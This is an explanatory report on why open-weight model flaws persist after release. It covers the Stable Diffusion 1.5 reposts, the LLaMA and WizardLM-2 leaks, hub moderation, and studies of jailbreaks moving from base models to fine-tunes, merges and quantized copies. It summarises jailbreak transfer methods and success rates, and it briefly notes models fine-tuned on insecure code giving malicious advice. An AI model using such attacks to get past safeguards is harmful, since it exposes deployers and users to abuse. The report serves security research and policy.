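# Why vulnerabilities in released open weights cannot be patched

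## How fixes reach software and hosted models but not released weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1. Companies, universities and hobbyists keep copies on their own machines, alter them and build products on them, and the developer has no technical control over those copies. When someone discovers a fault in released software, the vendor sends users an update. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but every copy already downloaded stays as it is until its holder changes it.

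### Weights, open release and derivatives

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, its weight, which determines how strongly one unit acts on the next. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, and many writers use the two words interchangeably. Large models have billions of weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the main training stage of a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The developer then uses shorter rounds of training to teach the model, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests. The result is a file of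 numbers, and anyone with the file, a program to do the arithmetic and a large enough computer can run the model.

Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Such a model is called closed, or hosted. Other developers upload the weights to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face from which people download models. Bengio and colleagues point out that most of these open-weight releases are not fully open source, because the developer withholds the training data and code. A user who finds a fault can therefore alter the weights but cannot correct the original data and retrain the model.

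A deployer is a person or organization that runs a model in a product or service, and many deployers run a modified version of the original release. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and adds training, quantization or merging, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code. The original release is called the base model, and its derivatives come in three kinds. A fine-tune is the base model after further training on new data, such as legal contracts or text in a neglected language. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. A quantized copy stores the same weights at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the storage to roughly a quarter.

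Derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from metadata that records which model another came from. It found that models in the same family significantly resemble each other.

Models in a family can share flaws. A flaw is any model behavior that breaks a safety, security or other policy, and a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A jailbreak, for instance, is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against its user's interest. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has planted in the model to appear only under a chosen trigger. Memorization occurs when the weights store training text that the model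 can reproduce. In each case the weakness or stored text is in the weights, so every copy of the file contains it, although a derivative may differ enough to lose it. Researchers have measured how often jailbreaks carry over to fine-tunes.

### Three steps: making, delivering, replacing

To patch a vulnerability, someone has to correct it, and the corrected version has to reach the machines running the faulty one and replace it.

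| Step | Ordinary software | Model behind an API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Programmers rewrite the faulty code | The developer trains the model further or adds a filter around it | The developer trains the model further |
| Delivering | The installed program fetches the update | The developer loads new weights onto its own servers | The developer uploads a new file, which holders must find and download |
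| Replacing | The installer overwrites the old files | The developer switches all traffic to the new version | Each holder decides, and derivatives need rebuilding |

A researcher who finds a security hole in a web browser normally tells the vendor privately, and both sides keep quiet for an agreed period, called the embargo. This practice is known as coordinated disclosure. Programmers fix the faulty code and test it, and the vendor releases the update with an advisory, a public notice that names the flaw, the versions affected and what to do. The browser automatically checks the vendor's server, downloads the new version and installs it at the next restart. Some copies miss the fix because people switch updates off, manufacturers stop supporting older devices, or programs contain a forgotten old copy of a faulty component. But the vendor can reach most installed copies through the update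 system it built into the browser.

The developer of a hosted model can deliver a fix by replacing the model on its own servers. The next request then goes to the new model, whether or not the customer has heard of the flaw. The developer may keep an old version available for customers who depend on it, but it also decides when to switch that version off. Before any new training is finished, it can filter the model's inputs and outputs or close an attacker's account.

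Downloaded weights are data and contain no update routine. The developer can upload a corrected version and announce it, but often has no list of the people who need it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, that developers can no longer observe deployments once the weights are out. Updates then work only if downstream developers adopt them. A developer can supply a filter with the weights, and Tse and colleagues think this worthwhile against accidental misuse, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter off.

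Some deployments of open-weight models fall in between. A deployer can set its software to load the newest file from the hub at every start, so updates arrive much as they do in a browser. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can replace it for all its customers at once. In both cases, whoever runs the copy controls whether it is patched, and the original developer controls this only for copies it runs itself.

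### An example: version 1.1 and a company three steps away

Suppose a developer publishes version 1.0 of a model. A legal software firm fine-tunes it on contracts. A hobbyist merges that fine-tune with another one, trained on German text, and a volunteer quantizes the merge so that it runs on a single graphics card. A company builds its customer service on the quantized copy. Someone then finds a jailbreak in version 1.0, and the developer publishes version 1.1, a successor model that resists it. The company's product does not change at all. To benefit from the correction, the company has to do the following, in this order:

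1. Learn that version 1.1 exists and that its own model descends from version 1.0. The page of the quantized copy may name only the merge.
2. Test whether the jailbreak works on its own copy, since fine-tuning, merging and rounding may each have changed the response.
3. Repeat both fine-tunes on version 1.1. This takes the original training data and settings, which belong to the legal software firm and to whoever made the German model.
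4. Merge the two new fine-tunes, and check that the old proportions still give a good result.
5. Quantize the new merge.
6. Test the outcome twice over, for the jailbreak and for the quality of the customer service.
7. Put the new model into the product and take the old one out.

The company can hand some of this work back to the people upstream, but then it has to wait for them, and any of them may have lost interest or no longer have the data.

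The third item covers both fine-tunes because, according to *Model Merging* (2026), the models in a merge must all be fine-tuned from the same base model. The experiments it describes used 27 models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. If version 1.1 is version 1.0 with a little more training, an old fine-tune might still combine with a new one, but it would bring uncorrected weights into the average. Repeating the fine-tunes is also risky. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so training on the contracts or the German text could undo part of the correction in version 1.1.

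Quantizing can undo the correction as well. Quantized weights can take only certain fixed values, so a change smaller than half the distance between two neighboring values rounds back to the old value. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured this in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, using NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5. They trained an adapter, a compact set of changes added to the existing weights, to correct small lapses in long programming tasks, such as repeating a step that has already failed. The adapter's typical change was 1.5% of the distance between values, and only 2.6% of the weights changed by at least half that distance.

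In the standard 16-bit release, 34% of the update survived, measured by its overall size. In NVIDIA's quantized release of the same model, 7% survived, and no stored value changed in the parts with 4-bit weights. Rounding keeps the changes that are large relative to the local rounding step, whatever their importance, so the surviving part was not simply a weaker form of the correction. Sandha and colleagues avoided this by applying the rounding during training, so that the training worked on the part that would survive. Their 16-bit release then scored 69.1 on a programming benchmark, against 60.7 for the original. A security correction may be larger than this adapter, and more of it would then survive. The company still cannot rely on the developer's tests of version 1.1 and has to test the quantized copy it will run.

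An add-on that works on many derivatives would avoid the need to retrain each one. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tests whether one safety patch per base model can work on that model's public fine-tunes. Even if a patch worked on all of them, each deployer would still have to get it and attach it.

### Why the correction itself is imprecise

Everything so far assumes that version 1.1 is free of the flaw. A software vendor can often be fairly sure of this, because the fault is in particular lines of code and a test that failed before the change passes after it. A model has no such lines, and the many weights that produce a flawed response also help produce all its other responses. Developers therefore usually correct a behavior by training the model on examples of the right behavior. This can leave part of the flaw in place, and it can also disturb behavior that was fine.

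Developers try to correct for jailbreaks and prompt injections by writing their own attacks and training the model to resist them. But the flaw is the model's tendency to comply, so an attacker can try to get around the training by rewording the request. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes a public contest that produced over 60,000 successful prompt injections. According to developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025, attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. That rate had been falling, so the training does help, but it does not remove the flaw the way correcting a line of code can.

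The same update gives an example of side effects. Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. That training was harmful by design, but it shows that a narrow change can affect a model's behavior well outside the area it targets.

*LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team improved a model already in service. The model was weak at competitive programming, which is a missing skill rather than a security flaw, but the method of correction is the same. Because a model can fail a task once and solve it the next time, the team counted a task as a failure only if the model got it wrong in all three attempts in each of three runs. From these failures they derived new problems with worked solutions, and they replaced weaker training material with 9,697 of the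 solutions. They accepted the new version only if its programming scores rose and its scores on two mathematics tests fell by no more than one point.

In a controlled trial with 3,412 of these examples, the share of contest problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose by a statistically significant 2.59 points, to about 15%. To establish this, the team ran each version 16 times on each benchmark. Rajbahadur and colleagues contrast this with tests of ordinary software, which give the same answer every time. A team correcting a model has to judge from statistics whether the correction worked, and it won't notice a regression that none of its benchmarks covers.

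Hosted models have the same difficulty, but a host can release an imperfect correction, see how attackers respond and release a better one a few days later. The company in the example would have to repeat its seven steps to release a better correction.

### What "cannot be patched" means

Released open weights "cannot be patched" only in the sense that the developer cannot recall the old version or replace it remotely. The developer can still publish a corrected version for deployers to adopt, and deployers can put their own filters around the old one.

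Under the heading "Sharing model weights is irreversible", Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 report that once weights are public, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". A hub can take a model down, which they consider a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a determined person can still get the model if someone has stored the file or uploaded it elsewhere. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, is still in circulation after its publisher withdrew it. Developers who build on the weights inherit their flaws. According to the report, hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to everyone, while an open-weight developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt one. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, also states that a release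 "cannot feasibly be reversed", and adds that this holds for all digital data on the internet.

Old copies remain for two reasons. Some deployers would update but have not heard of the flaw or cannot rebuild what they run. Better records and clearer advisories would help them, but would not stop attackers who want the flawed version from keeping it. Attackers can also create flaws by tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove its safeguards or alter its behavior. They can do this to a corrected release too.

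Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a proprietary model later but cannot close an open one. A developer in doubt can therefore offer the model through an API first, fix the problems that users and attackers find, and publish the weights afterwards. How much this irreversibility should matter depends partly on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones by risk, and a red rating before release suspends publication. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, their framework includes no way to recall it, and the response falls to hubs, deployers and the other organizations around the model.

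## Stable Diffusion 1.5: a model withdrawn by its publisher and still in circulation

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from written descriptions. Runway, a New York company, published the weights on Hugging Face in October 2022 and deleted them in August 2024. Between those dates, a Stanford researcher found child sexual abuse images in the dataset used to train the model and recommended that people stop distributing many of the models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Others have since re-uploaded the same weights to Hugging Face, and the most popular copy was downloaded about 1.5 million times in one month of early 2026.

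### The training data and the Stanford report

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on images from LAION-5B, an index of billions of captioned links to images on the web. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched this index for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He compared the images' hashes, or digital fingerprints, with those of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA also matches resized or slightly altered copies. To find abuse images not yet in any database, he used classifiers and searched for images that closely resembled known ones. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and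 Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. The search found many hundreds of known abuse images and many new ones that outside parties verified.

The abuse images numbered in the hundreds among billions. Thiel, quoted by 404 Media, wrote that their number did not necessarily mean they drastically changed the output, since a model can also combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children. He thought they probably still had some influence, and that repeated copies of one image could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety organization Thorn attributes the problem both to the abuse images and to training on explicit pictures of adults alongside harmless pictures of minors. Removing only the abuse images and retraining would therefore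 have corrected part of the flaw at best.

Thiel also recommended that existing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted by Courthouse News. Publishers and hubs control only the distribution.

LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the index, took it offline at once. Thiel said in an interview carried by Fortune (2023) that such a scrape of the whole internet should have stayed within a research operation, or at least received far more rigorous attention before its release. The Stanford Internet Observatory adds that the distribution of an open dataset is hard to stop when no central authority hosts the images. In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned index with more than 2,000 links removed. Developers can use it to train new models, but its release did not change the weights of Stable Diffusion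 1.5.

### Runway deletes its repository

Runway's repository stayed up for eight months after the report. It had already stayed up after one takedown request, which arose from a rights dispute between Runway and Stability AI, the London company behind the Stable Diffusion series. In the public discussion *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face flagged the repository as having disputed rights, asked both companies to comment and said it might disable the page later. Stability AI released a successor, Stable Diffusion 2.0, in November 2022 after filtering explicit images out of the training data, but many users stayed with 1.5.

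On August 29, 2024, Runway removed the model from Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". The statement does not mention the Stanford findings. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still publicly accessible. The timing suggests a connection, but Runway's statement does not confirm one. Thiel was still calling for the withdrawal of "tainted models" at that point.

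If a company says it retired a research model because it was not being maintained, deployers have no particular reason to check their products for a safety problem.

### The reposts and their downloads

By September 7, nine days after the deletion, the weights were back on the hub under an account called *SD v1.5*, whose profile lists one team member and an interest in "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". Comfy-Org, named after the image-generation program ComfyUI, keeps another copy. Its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page states that one of the files is "hash-identical" to Runway's, meaning that the file is unchanged. The page also says that the model is several generations behind and is preserved for technical reasons such as testing old models. The license allows people to redistribute the weights.

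Hugging Face shows how often users downloaded a model in the past month. The figure for Runway's own repository comes from *stable*, a list by the user aaaaxaaaa, and the latest figure comes from a list called *Image Generation*. The two figures in between come from the reposting account's page.

| Date of the figure | Repository | Downloads in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Runway's original, weeks before deletion | 5.41 million |
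| April 2025 | Main repost | 3.77 million |
| November 2025 | Main repost | 2.36 million |
| March 2026 | Main repost | 1.51 million |

Downloads of the main copy fell by 72% in about 19 months. The deletion may explain some of the drop, but a model from 2022 would have lost users to newer ones anyway, and nobody can separate the two effects from these figures. In March 2026 the repost's download count was still close to the 1.78 million of Stable Diffusion XL, a later official model. Comfy-Org's archive added another 163,000. Download counts also don't measure the number of users. A server that fetches the model at every start adds to the count each time, while a person who saved the file in 2022 and has used it daily since adds nothing.

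### What changed for users and what stayed the same

Many programs find a model by its repository name. When Runway deleted the page, software that requested the old name got an error unless it had already stored the file. A user who wanted to train the model further mistook this error for a licensing problem and asked for access on Hugging Face's forum, in aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. Someone replied with the address of the repost. On the page of a model that depends on Stable Diffusion 1.5, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others in *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down* that Runway's version was gone and that they should use another.

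So the deletion broke some deployers' software. They learned that the source had moved, and usually fixed the fault by changing one name in a line of code and keeping the same weights. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, from flishh's copy of the repost, opens with a notice that the copy is a mirror not affiliated with Runway. The card warns of adult material in LAION-5B but does not mention the abuse images.

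The loss of the official page also left users to decide which uploader to trust. Anyone who recorded Runway's hash can check whether a copy is unchanged, but most people go by the name and the number of downloads, which can both mislead. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an upload that imitated a genuine OpenAI model and copied its description almost word for word. It reached about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, a count the attackers may have inflated, before Hugging Face disabled it. The data-stealing malware was installed by a script, not by the weights. Nobody has reported anything similar in the main reposts of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but people are easier to deceive in this way when the model they are looking for has no official page.

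Deletion had no effect on files that people had already saved, and little effect on derivatives. In April 2025, eight months after Runway removed the model, the page for a small adapter, jwl25b's *LoRA text2image fine-tuning*, showed 2,562 adapters based on the deleted model. Adapters cannot run without the original weights, but reposted copies of the weights kept them usable, and people went on making new ones. *ClayCanvas* (Satyam, 2026), an adapter for an artistic style, still names Runway's missing repository as its base. *DiffusionLAIR SD1.5*, a fine-tune, names both the old repository and its "current base-model mirror".

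Harmful use also continued. In the November 2024 case study, Thorn reported that derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been further trained on adult sexual content were still the most popular means of generating abuse images in dark-web communities. Some offenders trained them further on actual abuse images. People who already have a working derivative on their own machines can keep using it without Runway's page. However, three months is a short time to look for an effect of the deletion, and Thorn may have collected some of its evidence earlier.

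### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

Runway left the weights in public for almost two years. Two language models spread after much less exposure.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to switch off. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but these could not reach the people exchanging the file directly. Within weeks, volunteers had written software that ran quantized copies on ordinary laptops.

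The license still restrained people who wanted to follow it. The academic team behind Vicuna, a well-known fine-tune, at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to a copy of the original. Companies planning to sell products had good reason to avoid the leaked weights. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for download under a license that permitted most commercial use, and the leaked version soon lost its appeal.

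Researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took it down about a day later. They explained on X that they had missed a required toxicity test, which checks whether a model produces abusive or hateful text. They promised to republish the model after finishing the test, but did not. Users had copied the weights before the takedown, and they uploaded them to Hugging Face under other names, which the model's license allowed.

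Microsoft had not announced any flaw, so the copies may have been harmless, but the team did not yet know. A check that takes a few days delays publication only slightly, and it is much less useful if done the day after.

### Removal by the hub

In these cases the publisher, or for LLaMA the developer, tried to withdraw a model. A hub can also choose to remove every copy it hosts, whoever uploaded it. The reposts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 show that Hugging Face does not do this merely because the original publisher has left the site.

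Users can report a repository, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. An older statement by Hugging Face lists measures for a model that users flag as high risk: making it less visible, asking the owner to make it private, or requiring people to request access. The current content policy, as ConductAtlas recorded it in May 2026, goes further and subjects clear violations to "immediate action". It prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code.

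Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the newsletter Transformer on November 11, looked at how the company applies this. In early October Hugging Face had removed a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. The model was a derivative of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Another GLM-5.3 derivative by the same uploader, also without safeguards, remained available to users who accepted certain conditions. Many models from other people also remained available, among thousands on the hub with their safeguards removed.

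The policy depends on what a model was "designed" for. A model that no longer refuses requests can help with an attack, but its maker may have intended it for something else. That could explain why Hugging Face removed the model with attacks in its name and left the one without. It does not explain the third GLM-5.3 derivative that Stokel-Walker found, which was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one such model and not others. An earlier Transformer report, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, had also found sexual deepfake models on the hub that broke its content policy.

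Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished model to everyone was different. This is the best argument for removal, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes a takedown as a barrier to casual malicious users. The barrier is lower when a second hub offers the same files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that after payment processors pressured the image-model site Civitai into banning models that imitate real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. In November 2026 Hugging Face disabled five models whose files contained malware, but Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that a copy of one was still available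 on Ollama, another source of downloadable models.

Hubs could make re-uploading harder by sharing the hashes of removed files and checking new uploads against them. This check would catch the Comfy-Org copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that is identical to Runway's file, but it would miss the 16-bit version of the model in the same archive because the lower precision changes the hash. It would also miss fine-tunes and merges, so a hub that wanted to remove a whole family of models would first have to work out which models belong to it.

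## Jailbreaks found on a base model that also work on its fine-tunes

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model often keeps its version private, so outsiders cannot download it and sometimes cannot even send it requests. But anyone can download the base model and search it for jailbreaks. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often these jailbreaks also work on the fine-tune. With the paper's strongest method, the average rate was between 62.6% and 89.0%, depending on the base model.

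### Eight base models and forty fine-tunes

The eight base models have 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3, two generations of Qwen, and one model each from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Baichuan series. All are chat versions, which their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems. Each fine-tuning run made one pass through its dataset.

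The attacker in this experiment has a complete copy of the base model and knows that the target was fine-tuned from it, but doesn't know the fine-tuning data or settings and never receives an answer from the target. The attacker prepares the attack using only the base model and their own fine-tunes of it. The assumption that attackers know the base is realistic. Some companies, such as the makers of the coding tools Replit and Phind, have named the open models behind their products, and Tan and colleagues cite research that identified the base from a model's answers with over 90% accuracy.

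The main test used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests that a model should refuse. For each request, the researchers prepared one prompt and gave it to both the base model and the fine-tune. Another language model then judged whether the answers were harmful. The transfer success rate is the share of all prompts that get a harmful answer from both models. If 87 of 100 prompts work on the base model and 70 of those 87 also work on the fine-tune, the rate is 70%.

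An automatic judge can mistake nonsense for a harmful answer, so two people read 50 of the answers it had counted as successes on a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 complied with the request but were vague or incomplete. The published rates therefore include some answers of little use to an attacker.

Without a jailbreak, the base models and the fine-tunes refused almost all the harmful requests. A company that tests its fine-tune only with plain harmful requests would conclude that the safety training had survived, and would miss the inherited jailbreaks.

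### Results by method

The range of 62.6% to 89.0% comes from one method. A standard method from 2023 reached only 9.4% to 39.6% with prompts prepared on the base model, and a more recent one reached 26.2% to 76.4%. A well-known role-playing prompt, not tailored to the base model, worked at most 9% of the time and never on the fine-tunes of Llama 2. The success rate on fine-tunes therefore depends at least as much on the attack as on the model. The strongest method's result shows how much of the weakness an attacker can exploit with the techniques of 2025.

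Fine-tuning did remove some of it. On the base models themselves, the strongest method succeeded with 82% to 100% of the requests.

Keeping the fine-tune private also made the attacker's work harder. When Tan and colleagues gave the standard method full access to the fine-tune, it succeeded 29.6% to 70.2% of the time. With access to only the base model, its success rate fell by 44% to 68%. But the strongest method, working from the base model, did better on all eight families than the standard method did with the fine-tune's own weights. Better attack methods therefore remove much of the protection a company gets from secrecy.

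### Is the weakness inherited or common to all models?

A prompt may work on a fine-tune because it works on most chat models, not because the fine-tune inherited a weakness from its base model. One comparison in the experiment helps separate these explanations. The researchers prepared prompts on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, which is itself derived from Llama 2, and tried them on fine-tunes of all eight base models. The prompts worked 40.2% of the time on the fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and 0.6% to 21.8% of the time on the others.

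The lowest figure, 0.6%, was for the fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B. Meta made both models in the same series but trained their weights separately. So the weakness these prompts exploit seems to come from a particular set of weights, and a similar model by the same developer may not have it.

The fine-tunes of Baichuan 2 were not simply harder to attack than those of Llama 2 7B. With the standard method and the matching base model, attacks succeeded 39.6% of the time on the Baichuan 2 fine-tunes and 24.4% on the Llama 2 7B fine-tunes. With the prompts from Llama 2 and Vicuna, attacks on the Baichuan 2 fine-tunes succeeded only 21.8% of the time, less often than attacks on the Llama 2 7B fine-tunes.

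The strongest method depends less on using the matching base model. Tan and colleagues also tried it with the wrong base model, and many of these mismatched pairs still had success rates above 60%. Prompts from Qwen 7B worked better on a fine-tune of DeepSeek's model than on one of Qwen 7B, though in most cases the matching base gave the highest rate. Some of the 62.6% to 89.0% success rate therefore comes from a weakness that many chat models share, which would remain if a company switched to another base model. The experiment does not show how much of the rate this shared weakness explains.

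Jailbreaks also transfer between fine-tunes of the same base model. Prompts prepared on one fine-tune of Llama 2 7B worked on the other four at moderate rates. Someone who discovers a jailbreak in a product built on an open-weight model should therefore suspect that it also works on the base model and its other derivatives, though they may not be able to find those derivatives.

### Adapters, preference training and quantized copies

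Many derivatives come from methods other than ordinary fine-tuning. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer trains only an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. In preference training, a developer trains the model to give answers that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate more highly. Tan and colleagues tested both, as well as quantized copies. All the models in the table learned from the same dataset of general instructions. The figures are transfer success rates in percent for the strongest jailbreak method.

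| Base model | Ordinary fine-tune, 16-bit | LoRA | With further preference training | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69 | 72 | 62 | 66 | 70 |
| Llama 2 13B | 62 | 66 | 54 | 62 | 57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 79 | 71 | 83 | 77 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 83 | 85 | 70 | 86 | 79 |
| Qwen 7B | 76 | 77 | 68 | 76 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81 | 82 | 76 | 85 | 80 |
| Gemma 7B | 71 | 71 | 60 | 72 | 69 |
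| Baichuan 2 7B | 82 | 84 | 74 | 80 | 82 |

Preference training lowered the rate for every model, by 5 to 13 points. It used a ready-made scoring model, and training against these particular jailbreaks might lower the rate further. The other differences are small. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits barely weakened the jailbreaks, although it removed most of the small correction that Sandha and colleagues tested. This is probably because the rounded weights still approximate the original ones, including whatever makes the model vulnerable.

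On two other lists of harmful requests, HarmBench and MaliciousInstruct, the strongest method had success rates of 54.4% to 88.2% and 68.8% to 93.4%, respectively. The result therefore does not depend on one list, although all three consist of similar short requests. The rates were 58% to 85% on smaller models of 1.1 to 3 billion parameters, and 52% to 64% on two Llama models of 70 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the researchers trained only LoRA adapters, and they state that they do not know whether the result would hold for a full fine-tune of such a large model.

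All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers made the fine-tunes themselves in short training runs. When they varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data for one fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, the jailbreaks worked about as often. A company that trains for much longer, or on far more data, could produce a model that differs more from the base. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tunes inherit jailbreaks, but its percentages are a poor guide to newer models.

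### Why the flaw survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights only to reduce errors on the new examples. If those examples are mathematics problems, the process never measures how the model responds to a jailbreak, so it makes no changes aimed at correcting that response. The response may still change as a side effect, which is probably why some of the jailbreaks stop working.

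The changes from fine-tuning are also small. Tan and colleagues used a low learning rate, which limits how far the weights move at each step. In their LoRA experiments, the adapter for Llama 2 7B had about 0.06% as many parameters as the model, and the original weights did not change.

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. These lists, called internal representations, include information about whether a request is harmful. Earlier research that Tan and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on harmless data preserves most of their structure.

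The researchers tested whether the base model's representations already indicate which jailbreaks will survive fine-tuning. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the base model's representations of jailbreak prompts, which prompts also worked on some of its fine-tunes. They then tested the classifier on a fine-tune it had no data about. For Llama 2 7B, predictions from about the 15th layer onward were right roughly 75% of the time or more, even when the new fine-tune was the only one for mathematics.

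So whether a jailbreak still works after fine-tuning depends considerably on the base model, and less on what the company trains its version to do. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model uses features of its representations to recognize what it should refuse, and that a jailbreak that survives fine-tuning steers the text away from those features. Fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the features in place, so the same prompt avoids them again. The classifier's success fits this explanation but does not prove it, since a feature can predict an outcome without causing it.

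Researchers had seen the same inheritance in text classifiers, an older kind of model that sorts text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. An attacker tries to make a classifier err by altering a few characters or words. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, collected 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face and tested ten chains in which one model was a fine-tune of another. Of the altered texts that fooled the upstream model, 71.3% also fooled the model fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning made BERT models easier to fool on average but made Electra models harder to fool.

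In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) used only the public image-processing part of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, to make barely visible changes to pictures. The altered pictures misled more than 20 systems built on CLIP, including systems that describe pictures or answer questions about them. These attacks cause mistakes rather than forbidden answers, so the percentages are not comparable with those for jailbreaks. But the mechanism is similar, because in both cases the downstream model still depends on what the upstream model learned.

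### Merges

The arithmetic of a simple merge shows why a flaw in the base model can survive it. Suppose a particular weight is 0.80 in the base model, 0.82 in one fine-tune and 0.79 in another. The average of the two fine-tunes is 0.805. In general, if the base value is b and the two fine-tunes have changed it by d₁ and d₂, then

merged weight = ½(b + d₁) + ½(b + d₂) = b + ½d₁ + ½d₂.

The merge keeps the full base value and half of each change. If the two changes point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the merge ends up closer to the base model than its parents are. More elaborate methods use other proportions or leave out some of the changes.

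Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, tested jailbreaks on merges from six of the same base models. Two of the researchers also worked on *One Leak Away*, so this is not independent confirmation. The team again made five fine-tunes of each base. They merged two to serve as the target and prepared the prompts on merges of the other three, repeating this for all ten possible pairs. The target merges refused nearly all plain harmful requests, but the prepared prompts succeeded 61.3% to 89.1% of the time. For Llama 2 7B, the team also tried six merging methods and copies at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, and the success rates stayed between 56.6% and 68.9%.

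The same prompts did much worse on merges from a different base model, which again suggests that the weakness comes from the base. They also did worse on unmerged fine-tunes, where they succeeded 27% to 51% of the time. Zhe and colleagues conclude that the weakness arises mainly from merging. This does not follow, because they had prepared the prompts on merges, so the prompts should work best there anyway.

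The method that reached 26.2% to 76.4% in the earlier experiment allows a fairer comparison, because both teams used it with prompts from the base model. For all six base models, the rate on merges was only 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points higher than on fine-tunes. Even this gap may come from a difference in counting, since Zhe and colleagues count a prompt even if it fails on the base model. This evidence suggests that merges inherit jailbreaks about as readily as fine-tunes do.

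Merging can also change a model's refusals, because the parents do not always contribute equally. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merging a model trained to classify with one trained to refuse everything. The merged models refused and lost most of their ability to classify. Training for refusal had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as training for classification, so the refusal model dominates the result of the formula above, even though each parent has a share of one half.

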